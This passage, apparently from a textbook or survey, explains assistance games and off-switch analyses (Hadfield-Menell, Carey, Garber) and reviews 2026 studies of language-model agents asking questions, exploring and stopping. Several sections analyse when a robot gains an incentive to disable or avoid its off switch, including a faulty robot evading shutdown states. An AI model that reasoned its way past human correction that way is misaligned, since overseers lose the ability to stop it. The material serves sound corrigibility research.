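If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to the person and one of each is worth 1. But a robot that expects people to make whatever they like best will conclude from two staples only that θ is below 0.5. It will act on the average, 0.25, and make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, the robot will make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore give up 0.02 now to gain 4.1 later. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

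Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that in at least one optimal pair of policies, both players' choices depend on the past only through the state of the world and the robot's belief state about θ. The robot therefore does not have to remember everything the person has done. The game reduces to a POMDP, like the tiger game, with a hidden state for each combination of s and θ. The result assumes that the person and the robot can agree on their policies beforehand, which real users and their robots rarely do.

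### A written reward as a clue

Writing a reward is a human action, so a robot can treat the reward, too, as evidence of what the person wants. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target across grass and dirt. Her reward favours dirt over grass but does not mention lava, because the maps she has in mind have none. A robot that takes her reward literally will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

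Their method assumes that a designer tends to write rewards that work well in the environment she is thinking of. If w is the true reward, w̃ the written one and M̃ that environment, then

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β · the expected true reward of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃)

where a higher β means a more skilful designer. Alice would hardly have written her reward if she loved grass, so the robot learns that she prefers dirt. But on maps without lava, her reward works equally well whether she hates lava or doesn't mind it. By Bayes' rule, the robot should be as unsure about lava after reading her reward as it was before.

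This uncertainty does not by itself keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose crossing a lava cell is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or 10, and a detour costs 2 points. Crossing is worth 0 on average, so an agent that maximises expected value will cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore use a more cautious rule, which scores each path by its worst plausible reward. Crossing then scores −10 and the detour −2, so the robot takes the detour. They acknowledge that such a robot would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold.

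An agent that maximises expected value would do better to ask Alice what crossing is worth. If she told it, it would take the detour in the first case and cross in the other two, for an average of (−2 + 0 + 10)/3, or about 2.7. It should therefore ask her unless doing so would reduce the value by at least that much. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect such follow-up questions to be important.

In the simulations, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one, even when it had no category for lava and received only 50 raw sensor readings for each cell. The method worked less well when a classifier first labelled each cell as grass, dirt or target. The labels were not a simple weighted sum of the readings, so it was harder for the robot to find a weighted-sum reward that matched the behaviour Alice's reward produced. In another test, two sensors gave matching readings on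 Alice's maps but different readings for lava, much as points and progress usually rise together in a boat race but did not in the lagoon. The robot went to the target that both sensors detected.

The prior has to include something close to the true reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) likewise assumes a prior over the possible true rewards and a practical way to update it. A robot that considered only rewards based on a cell's colour could not learn that Alice cared about the cell's temperature.

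### Letting a person decide

A robot with a fixed goal has a reason to disable its off switch because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the off-switch game to ask whether a robot that is unsure of its goal has a reason to leave the switch alone. In the game, the robot makes a single decision, whether to carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let a person either allow it or switch the robot off.

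Suppose the robot thinks its plan is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −12 with probability 0.4. The person knows which.

| Robot's choice | If the plan is good | If the plan is bad | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −12 | 1.2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The robot should let the person decide, even though it thinks the plan is probably good. Doing so is worth 6 − 1.2 = 4.8 points more than acting at once. This difference is the value of perfect information, as in the tiger game, but here the information is about the goal. The hidden fact is what the plan is worth to the person, and the percept is whether the person presses the switch. The information lets the robot avoid a 0.4 chance of losing 12 points, which is an expected loss of 4.8.

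For any belief about the plan's value U, the advantage of waiting over the robot's next best choice is the smaller of

P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]

which here are 6 and 4.8. Neither can be negative, so a robot never loses by deferring to a person who always chooses correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this result to the theorem that free information cannot lower the value of a decision.

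Waiting helps the robot only if the user's decision to press the off switch depends on whether the plan is good. If lightning switched the robot off half the time regardless of the plan, waiting would be worth only 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6, compared with 1.2 for acting at once, so the robot should act at once.

### When people make mistakes

Now let the person make the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Deferring is worth

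0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 12 × e = 6 − 10.8e

Deferring is better than acting at once, which is worth 1.2, as long as the error rate e is below 4.8/10.8, or about 0.44. With an error rate of 10%, deferring is still worth 4.92.

The same limit appears if the person only gives advice and the robot makes the decision. When the person says "stop", carrying on has an expected value above zero only if e is greater than 0.44. The robot therefore leaves the switch alone exactly when it would have followed the person's advice. Its deference depends on its beliefs about the plan and the person, so a change in those beliefs can end it.

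One such change is that the robot becomes surer the plan is good. It then has less to gain from asking the user and tolerates fewer mistakes in the user's answers.

| Probability that the plan is good | Gain from deferring to a person who never errs | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 44% |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 0.12 | 1.2% |
| 0.999 | 0.012 | 0.12% |

At 99%, the robot should also act at once if it would lose more than 0.12 points by waiting for an answer. Russell and Norvig write that a machine has a positive incentive to let people switch it off if and only if it is uncertain about their objective. This is true if the person never errs and waiting for their answer loses no points. With a less reliable person, the robot must still be uncertain to have this incentive, but uncertainty may not be enough.

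Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference should sometimes end. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car knows its task and the toddler is a poor judge of how well the car is doing it. They model mistakes as more likely when less is at stake. The person allows a plan worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means a less reliable person. If β is 5, the person stops the good plan 12% of the time and allows the bad one 8% of the time, and deferring is worth about 4.9. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other beliefs and kinds of mistake. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) has the robot estimate the person's preferences from what they communicate, and again finds that a robot will defer to an imperfectly rational person only if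 it is uncertain.

A designer could keep the robot deferential by making it less sure than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots created the most value when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty did more harm when they had more actions to choose from. In the researchers' model, the switch is the robot's only source of information. A robot with another source might disable the switch, learn what it needed to know from that source and then decide for itself.

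### An error in the robot's own model

If the robot's confidence is justified, the person has little reason to object when it stops asking. But the confidence may come from a mistake. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers a programmer who gets a sign wrong in the robot's reward. In the example above, the robot might score the bad plan as 12 instead of −12. The person's press would still reveal which plan it was, but both plans would now seem worth carrying out to the robot. The information would have no value to the robot, so it would have no reason to obey.

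In Carey's example, a safe action is worth 1 and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on the person's preferences. One robot in ten has a sign error that makes it score the −50 as 54, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. In 5% of cases the robot is faulty and the action is harmful, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 0.95 × 2 = 1.9, so the person would be better off without the robot.

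Adding an off switch does not help if the robot chooses whether to obey it. If the programmers make shutdown automatic, the person can order the safe action and press the switch if the robot starts the risky one. A sound robot then earns 1 and a faulty one earns 0, so the expected value is 0.9. But if a faulty robot can reach its goal while avoiding every state where the switch works, it will do so, and the expected value becomes negative again.

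Carey concludes that the off switch should not depend on the robot having a correct prior and reward. He recommends a small shutdown module, simple enough for engineers to verify, in a robot that has no incentive to remove or avoid it. This is a strong objection to relying on uncertainty alone, because people need an off switch most when something else in the design has gone wrong. Uncertainty may still be useful, and Carey thinks an assistance game could include such a module.

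*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also adds something to the goal of helping the person. It proves that a small set of utilities guarantees that an agent accepts correction in one version of the off-switch game, and defines a test of whether the switch still works. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the right response to a shutdown request may depend on the circumstances, so designers should specify where an agent must not try to prevent one. Designers need to do this because of cases like the toddler in the car.

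### When each side knows something different

In the original game, the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its example, an assistant has some code that will delete files from a person's computer. The person knows whether the operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code scores 0.

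| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person should allow the code on version 2.0, where running it is worth 2 on average, and refuse it on version 1.0, where running it is worth −1, for an overall expected value of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the expected value rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Under the best policy, the assistant therefore doesn't ask the person half the time, even though the person is perfectly rational and shares its goal.

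Under this policy, when the assistant asks, the person can infer that the code is modern. If the assistant always asked, the person would learn nothing from the question. Telling the person the type of code would be better still. They would then run it only in the two cases where it works, for an expected value of (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the assistant could always defer. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, some best policy gives that side the whole decision, even if neither knows the full state.

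Smaller improvements in information can instead make the assistant ask less often. In a second version with three operating systems, the assistant always asks if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the full number, the assistant asks about only one of the two types of code, and the expected value rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also construct games in which allowing the assistant one more message changes it from always asking to almost never asking. How often an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it serves its user. But a designer who wants a reliable off switch may have to give up some expected value to keep the agent asking.

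Having several users creates another problem, because they may want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies a robot that watches several people play slot machines and then plays to maximise their combined payoff. Someone might choose a machine they don't prefer in order to influence the robot. Doing so means giving up some of their own payoff, and the paper examines how far this loss discourages misleading choices. Russell and Norvig raise a more basic difficulty, which is that even one person may not have consistent preferences for a robot to learn.

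### Building a house together

Early assistance games usually had about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in a version of the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A person builds a house from a plan that the assistant cannot see. The assistant can watch the person build and can place or break blocks itself. Each correct change scores 1 and each wrong change scores −1.

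An assistant trained with PPO, a standard learning method, learned to build almost nothing because most of the blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even with extra help in training, it built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from choosing what to do. A neural network predicts the block at each location and the person's next action, and a search program uses these predictions to compare possible plans.

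The researchers also needed a simulated person to train the assistants with. They recorded five people over 18 building sessions and found that models which assumed people simply maximise reward predicted their actions poorly and built much too fast. The best simulated person combined imitation of the recordings with some planning. The table gives results with this simulated person on houses not used in training.

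| Assistant | House completed | Person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 245 | – |
| Trained to imitate an expert assistant | 90% | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

Real people also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when they built alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. For example, if it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others. The imitating assistant learned from only about nine sessions of expert help, so imitation may do better with more data.

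Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training language models in the same way, with messages as the actions and a description of the user's task as the hidden goal. For a programming task, the goal could be a set of tests that the user cannot see. The assistant would then have a reason to fix bugs the user had not noticed, since pleasing the user would not be enough to score well.

Work in 2026 has dealt with some of the computational difficulty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to each learn a nearly optimal policy over repeated interactions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) gives an exact solution for cases where one step is enough to settle what the person wants, but notes that planning with full belief states is still too slow for a robot to do while it works. *Rational Clarification by Assistive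 Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts the game to language models, which can ask users what they mean. The assistant's model of the user deliberately differs from the simulated user in the tests, since no assistant will have a perfect model of a real user.

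## Language-model agents that must look, ask and stop

The assistance game gives a robot a reason to ask its user questions, but it does not show whether existing agents ask good ones. Researchers can test this on language-model agents, which work in a loop. The model writes an action, such as a search query or a question to the user. The surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text the model uses to choose its next action. In each round, the model can gather more information or commit to an answer.

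### Computing the best policy first

The clearest tests use tasks small enough that the experimenters can compute the best policy and compare each of the agent's decisions to look, ask or stop with what that policy would do. Zhang did this with the stories about unread records. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) uses a simpler game in which one of three boxes holds a prize worth 1. The agent can check a box, which multiplies its final reward by a factor γ, or name a box and end the game.

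If the prize has chances of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 of being in the three boxes, naming the first box at once has an expected value of 0.6. When γ is 0.8, checking boxes until the agent knows where the prize is has an expected value of 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.8) ≈ 0.74, so the agent should check. When γ is 0.5, the best plan that starts with a check has an expected value of only 0.5 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 0.45, so the agent should guess without checking.

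Ding and colleagues' rule is to name a box if its probability is above γ, and otherwise to check the likeliest one. This gives the right action in both cases above, but it is not always the best policy. If γ is 0.4 and the chances are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, an agent following the rule would check first, which is worth 0.27, when guessing immediately is worth 0.34. Agreement with the rule therefore measures rationality only approximately.

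The share of tasks an agent completes is a much worse measure. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents a search tool that sometimes stopped working. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, succeeded on 46% of questions when its prompt stated a limit of eight actions, and on 47% when the software made it answer after five useless results in a row. These success rates are nearly equal, but the two versions responded differently to a higher limit. With 16 actions allowed and a tool that never recovered, the first version typically answered at the sixteenth action instead of the eighth and gained nothing from the extra searches, while the second answered at the same point as before.

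### Looking around before the task is known

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, put agents into three text-based worlds with no task and up to 100 steps to explore. The worlds were a household, a science laboratory and one where the agent crafts objects from recipes it has to discover. For each world, the researchers listed facts a competent explorer should find, such as locations, objects and what the objects can do, and measured the share each agent found. They then put the agent's findings into the prompt of another model, always Qwen3-4B, which had to carry out tasks in the same world.

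| Agent that explored | Share of listed facts found | Change in later success, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2% | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after training on tasks | 12.6% | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 |
| Qwen3-4B after training on tasks | 18.8% | −0.8 |
| LLaMA3.1-8B | 30.9% | −1.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 |

The small models' findings made the later work slightly worse. The second model gave up nothing for the exploration, so a Bayesian agent in its place could not have expected to do worse with the findings than without them. But Qwen3-4B does not update by Bayes' rule, and Ye and colleagues suggest that a shallow or repetitive report acts as noise in its prompt. Some of the drops are small enough to be due to chance.

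Reinforcement learning on tasks made both Qwen models explore less. Ye and colleagues alternated this training with rounds that rewarded only the share of facts found. They used five task runs for every exploration run. Qwen2.5-7B's average success was 68.4% with task training alone and 70.9% with the alternating training, rising to 73.1% when the model could explore first. The model trained only on tasks did a percentage point worse when it explored first. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%.

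The measure weights every fact on the list equally, whether or not a later task depends on it. It therefore rewards broad exploration, but an agent that knows its task should often explore much less.

### Choosing the next experiment

In laboratory work the agent knows its goal, and each measurement uses part of a budget. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on seven sets of existing measurements. One set covers a chemical reaction with 1,728 possible combinations of base, ligand, solvent, concentration and temperature. The agent picks five combinations to test in each of ten rounds and sees the results before picking again.

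On average, no version of the agents beat the best statistical method for each dataset, although the models with full chemical information beat it on two of the seven datasets. Akke and colleagues also used a single statistical model to estimate how promising each chosen candidate looked and how uncertain its result was. The language models picked candidates with less uncertain results than nearly all the statistical methods, and they stayed close to combinations they had already tested.

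Yet 92% of the models' written reasoning mentioned exploring. A second language model rated how strongly each passage expressed an intention to explore. For models without a statistical tool, this rating did not correlate with how new or rare their chosen candidates were.

Akke and colleagues conclude that the models sincerely intend to explore and act on that intention, but cannot find uncertain candidates. An explicit instruction to explore changed nothing, while a tool that estimated uncertainty helped somewhat. Removing the list of past experiments from the prompt, so that the data were available only through the tool, made the largest difference. The agents then chose candidates about as uncertain as those Thompson sampling chooses, and their choices matched their stated intentions better. Sincerity is hard to establish from text, but the experiment does show that the problem lies in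 how the models use a list of results. It does not show that they should have explored more on these datasets, because removing the list had no clear effect on their scores.

The study also examined how the models updated their probabilities. A Bayesian agent cannot predict the direction of its next update, because its possible new probabilities average out to the present one, as the greenhouse controller's did. If an agent's high probabilities tend to fall and its low ones tend to rise, it is overreacting to new data. The five models overreacted at every stage, with or without chemical names in the prompt, even after a correction for errors in measuring their beliefs. A language model had to infer those beliefs from the agents' written reasoning, but inferring them from the agents' choices gave similar results.

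### Asking about facts that change the plan

A person who needs a plan often leaves out facts that the agent could learn by asking. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 such planning tasks in *From Questions to Decisions*, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, and can question a simulated operator who has several more facts about the day. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, so asking "any other constraints?" reveals nothing.

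An optimisation program calculates how much each hidden fact matters. A plan's loss ℓ is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. The value of learning whether fact h holds is

Δ = minₓ max { ℓ(x) if h is false, ℓ(x) if h is true }

where x ranges over all plans. This is the loss that the safest plan still risks if the agent does not ask. Unlike the value of information in the tiger game, it is a worst-case figure that ignores how likely the fact is.

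A fact that lowers the best possible result may not be worth asking about if it leaves the best choice unchanged. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup cuts the maximum profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the fact's value, Δ, is 0. The true price of maltose does change the blend, and its Δ is 0.093. A fact's value can also depend on which other facts the agent knows. In a task about shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride has a Δ of 0 by itself but 0.141 once the agent knows the other facts.

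The tasks also contain twins, which are facts that sound as important as the ones that matter but never change the best plan. In the ride task, vehicle 1 has to be back earlier than the records state, which affects the plan. Vehicle 2 also has to be back early, but the same plan is best either way. An agent that thinks about its plan should learn more of the relevant facts than of the twins.

| Model | Questions per task | First plan impossible to carry out | Loss of first plan | Loss when told everything | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
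|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol could solve nearly every problem when it had all the facts, so most of its loss came from not finding them out. Asking more questions was not enough. On 17 of the larger tasks, it asked an average of 11.2 questions but learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

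If the operator rejected a plan, the agent could revise it up to twice. The final losses of the first three models were almost equal, between 0.42 and 0.45, and even GLM-5.3 Flash, which had asked almost nothing, improved to 0.62. Because an agent learns from a rejection that something is wrong, Tang and colleagues use the first plan to judge how well the agent asked questions.

Tang and colleagues based the simulated operator on 79 sessions with 19 people. After a wrong plan, people left out the fact that would correct it in 43% of replies. The simulated operator left it out in 48%, and an ordinary simulated user in 7%. The main results come from one run per task. The researchers assigned a value to each fact but did not compute the best sequence of questions, so it is unclear how many relevant facts an ideal agent would find within the operator's limit of 15 messages.

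### Putting a price on a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, have a model make the calculation explicitly:

1. The model gives a probability to each thing the user might want or need.
2. For each candidate question, the model predicts the possible answers and how likely each is. It then estimates new probabilities as if it had received each answer.
3. The program uses these figures to calculate the question's value of information, then subtracts the cost of asking.
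4. If the best question has a positive result, the agent asks it and starts again. Otherwise it acts.

The method takes the stakes into account. In one test, a correct guess of an animal earned 1 point and a correct medical diagnosis earned 10. A question that raises the chance of being right by two percentage points therefore raises the expected score by 0.02 points for the animal and 0.2 for the diagnosis. If the agent loses 0.05 points for each question, it should ask this one only for the diagnosis.

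Dong and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on these guessing games, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without a threshold tuned for each task. The table gives Gemini's average score on the guessing games.

| Cost per question | Value-of-information method | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
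| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

When the penalty for asking questions was highest, the best alternative was to ask none. An agent with accurate probabilities could always do the same, so it should not expect a negative score. Gemini apparently overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less accurate for diagnoses.

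The method also looks only one question ahead, so it can miss questions that are useful only in combination. An agent in the tiger game can make the same mistake if it values each listen separately.

### Stopping when a source fails

In Zhang and colleagues' main test, an agent answered trivia questions that required two facts, using a search tool and at most eight actions. In some runs, the tool returned only unrelated paragraphs. In others, it recovered after one to three failures or began to fail at the third result, so an agent could not do well by always abandoning the tool or always sticking with it.

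After each result, the researchers asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, whether the result was useful. The models called a failing tool's results useless 97% to 100% of the time. But after five such results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 questions at that point and otherwise kept searching. When the software forced it to answer, it was right on 114 of them.

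Finding out what makes an agent stop is harder. If a tool fails from the start, a long run of useless results also means that little time is left, so an agent that considers only the time left may seem to respond to the evidence. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared decisions at the same step. They took the rate of answering when every result so far had seemed useless, and subtracted the rate when only the latest had seemed useless and an earlier one had seemed useful. The difference is zero if the agent considers only the time left, and positive if it responds to the run of useless results.

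| What the researchers added | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| The limit on actions | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0.00 |
| A written rule to stop after five useless results | −0.31 | +0.09 | −0.18 | +0.08 |
| The limit and a price for each search | −0.18 | −0.17 | −0.19 | +0.09 |
| Software that enforces the rule | +0.33 | +0.37 | +0.33 | +0.33 |

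A negative figure may be reasonable, because an agent with one useful result may already have enough to answer. A further analysis separated the two effects. Without help, each additional useless result still lowered the three smaller models' chance of answering by 1 to 2 percentage points. Showing them a running count of useless results did not lead them to stop based on that count either.

The enforced rule produces a positive figure by design, so its effect on the success rate is better evidence for it. Averaged over all kinds of failure, the rule raised the success rate by 2.6 to 9.7 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku. But the limit of five suits tools that recover within three failures. If a tool takes longer to recover, the rule may make the agent give up just before it does.

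Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose stopping partly followed the evidence without help. It still used up its budget on 45% of the questions where the rule would have stopped it. With a permanently broken tool, the rule raised its success from 40% to 51%. Letting Qwen3-32B reason at length made it stop too early. When the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered before seeing any real result on 47% of questions.

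### Choosing whom to rely on

Agents that can delegate work face a bandit problem, with other agents as the slot machines. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (Choi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Krishnamurthy and colleagues found in 2024 that language models explore too little in ordinary bandit problems. Choi and colleagues had a model delegate 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to either of two partners, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%. The model saw how often it had chosen each partner and how well each had done.

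Over 30 runs each, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 all tended to settle on one partner within a few rounds, often the worse one. An upper confidence bound rule kept trying both and usually favoured the better partner.

Choosing the worse partner in every round loses only five correct answers on average, and the two partners are hard to tell apart. After five questions each, the worse one would be ahead 26% of the time. Even the best policy for 50 rounds would therefore end up with the worse partner in some runs, but Choi and colleagues did not compute how often. Their result is good evidence that the models commit early, but weaker evidence of how many correct answers they lose by doing so.

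The problem also appeared in larger groups. On difficult science questions, GPT-5 could consult three smaller models but chose Qwen2.5-7B in 294 of 297 interactions. When ten agents each had different documents, prompting the model to balance exploration and exploitation in choosing partners worked worse than choosing them at random.

Choi and colleagues' remedy, MACE, takes the choice of partner away from the language model:

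1. For each possible partner, a small program records how much its answer differs from the agent's own and from the others' answers, how well it has done before, and which round it is.
2. A linear formula predicts from these how useful the partner will be, and the program adds a bonus for uncertainty.
3. The agent consults the partner with the highest total, and the program updates the formula from the result.

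This lowered regret in all the main tests, and the learned formula also worked on a new set of questions. But the program needs a score after each interaction while it learns, and a real agent may not have one.

### Giving the model the probabilities

Calibrate-Then-Act leaves the decision to the model but includes the probabilities and costs it needs in the prompt. A separate procedure estimates the probabilities.

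In the box game, Qwen3-8B followed Ding and colleagues' rule in 23% of games when it wasn't given the probabilities and 94% when it was. Part of this gain is unsurprising, since no agent can follow the rule without knowing the probabilities. But the probabilities alone were not enough, since the model followed the rule in only 20% of games when it had them but could not reason before acting.

A more realistic test asked factual questions. Qwen3-8B could answer from memory, which was right 23% of the time, or search first, which was right 58% of the time but multiplied the reward by γ. The agent should search if

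γ · P(right after searching) > P(right from memory)

The model's stated confidence was too unreliable for this comparison, with an average error of 0.62. Ding and colleagues used earlier questions to learn how often the model was right at each level of confidence, which cut the error to 0.03. With the corrected confidence in its prompt, the model's average reward rose from 0.283 to 0.293. An agent that ignored the individual question and searched whenever γ was above 0.226/0.578 = 0.39 would have earned about 0.26.

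In the third test, the agent had to read a data file whose format it could partly guess from the file's name. It could test its guess first or run its code straight away. After reinforcement learning, an agent without explicit probabilities always tested first, even when running the code carried only a small penalty. An agent trained with explicit probabilities adapted to the penalties, but its reward was only slightly higher (0.268 compared with 0.259). All three tests used only Qwen3-8B.

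### Training a model to ask

A user may ask for a company's operating loss without giving the year, when the table lists two years. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) train the model itself to handle such requests, using a method called CIGAsk. During training, the model earns a reward for its final answer and two further rewards.

The first teaches it how to ask. A frozen copy of the model calculates the probability of the correct answer with the user's reply in the conversation and again with the reply removed. The reward is based on

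ln P(correct answer | with reply) − ln P(correct answer | without reply)

If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is ln 3, about 1.1, and the method multiplies this gain by 0.3. A vague question that brings no useful reply scores about zero.

The second reward teaches the model when to ask. The model earns 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request and loses 0.3 for failing to ask. If the request is clear, it loses 0.3 for asking and earns nothing extra for answering directly.

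On questions about financial tables, Qwen2.5-7B with an ordinary prompt that allowed questions asked for clarification on about 33% of ambiguous requests and 41% of clear ones. After training with CIGAsk, it asked on about 87% of ambiguous requests and 26% of clear ones. Its answers scored 0.795 for overlap with the correct ones, compared with 0.581 for a version trained on example conversations, which never asked. When trained without the second reward, the model asked on only about 17% of ambiguous requests. Without the first reward, it still asked on about 76%, but its answers scored 0.744.

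The results come from one training run with a cooperative simulated user, and the method needs data in which ambiguous requests are labeled. The first reward measures how much a reply helps predict the answer, but does not account for the stakes or the user's time.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, use a similar reward to train a separate model that asks questions on an agent's behalf. In simulated customer service, the model raised success by 3.7% across five agents and added only 0.3 steps on average. Their simulated user reveals details only in reply to specific questions, because otherwise the model could earn the reward with generic ones. They score each question with the model they are training. Li and colleagues, however, found that replacing the frozen copy with the current model cut their answer score from 0.795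 to 0.607. The two studies used different tasks, so their results don't show which approach is better in general.

### Why the models fall short

One explanation is that training rewards only the final result. The most direct evidence comes from Ye and colleagues, who found that training on tasks reduced exploration and that adding a reward for exploration reversed the effect. Zhang and colleagues also tested Search-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to use a search engine. When the tool was broken, it kept searching until its budget ran out on 45% of questions. These results concern small open models, and none of the studies can show how training produced Claude Opus 4.5's much broader exploration.

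Poor probability estimates explain other failures. Qwen3-8B made better decisions when Ding and colleagues corrected its confidence, and Gemini's questions were not worth asking when they were expensive. But poor estimates cannot explain every failure, because Zhang and colleagues' agents judged the search results almost perfectly and still did not stop.

A model's actions can differ from the judgements it reports. Zhang and colleagues asked the models how likely they were to succeed if they continued and if they answered at once. Llama-3.1-8B's own estimates favoured answering at 595 points, but it answered at only 32 of them. The open models also made such judgements in their own reasoning, which suggests that they don't form them only when asked. Those judgements mostly agreed with the direct answers, and the agents rarely acted on them either.

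Akke and colleagues attribute agents' failures to a lack of ability, while Zhang and colleagues attribute them to a failure to act. Both can be right because some tasks are harder than others. Recognising an irrelevant paragraph is easy, but working out which of 1,728 reactions has the most uncertain result is hard. An agent has to estimate probabilities, compare the options and act on the comparison, and the fixes help with different steps. Ding and colleagues supply the estimates, Dong and colleagues use a program to make the comparison, and Zhang and colleagues use software to enforce the action.

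Stronger models often do better, but not at everything. Claude Opus 4.5 explored far more than the small models, Claude Sonnet 5 responded to some of the evidence that its tool had failed, and GPT-6.1 Sol made the best first plans. But more than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's first plans were impossible to carry out, and GPT-5 settled on a partner as hastily as Qwen2.5-7B.
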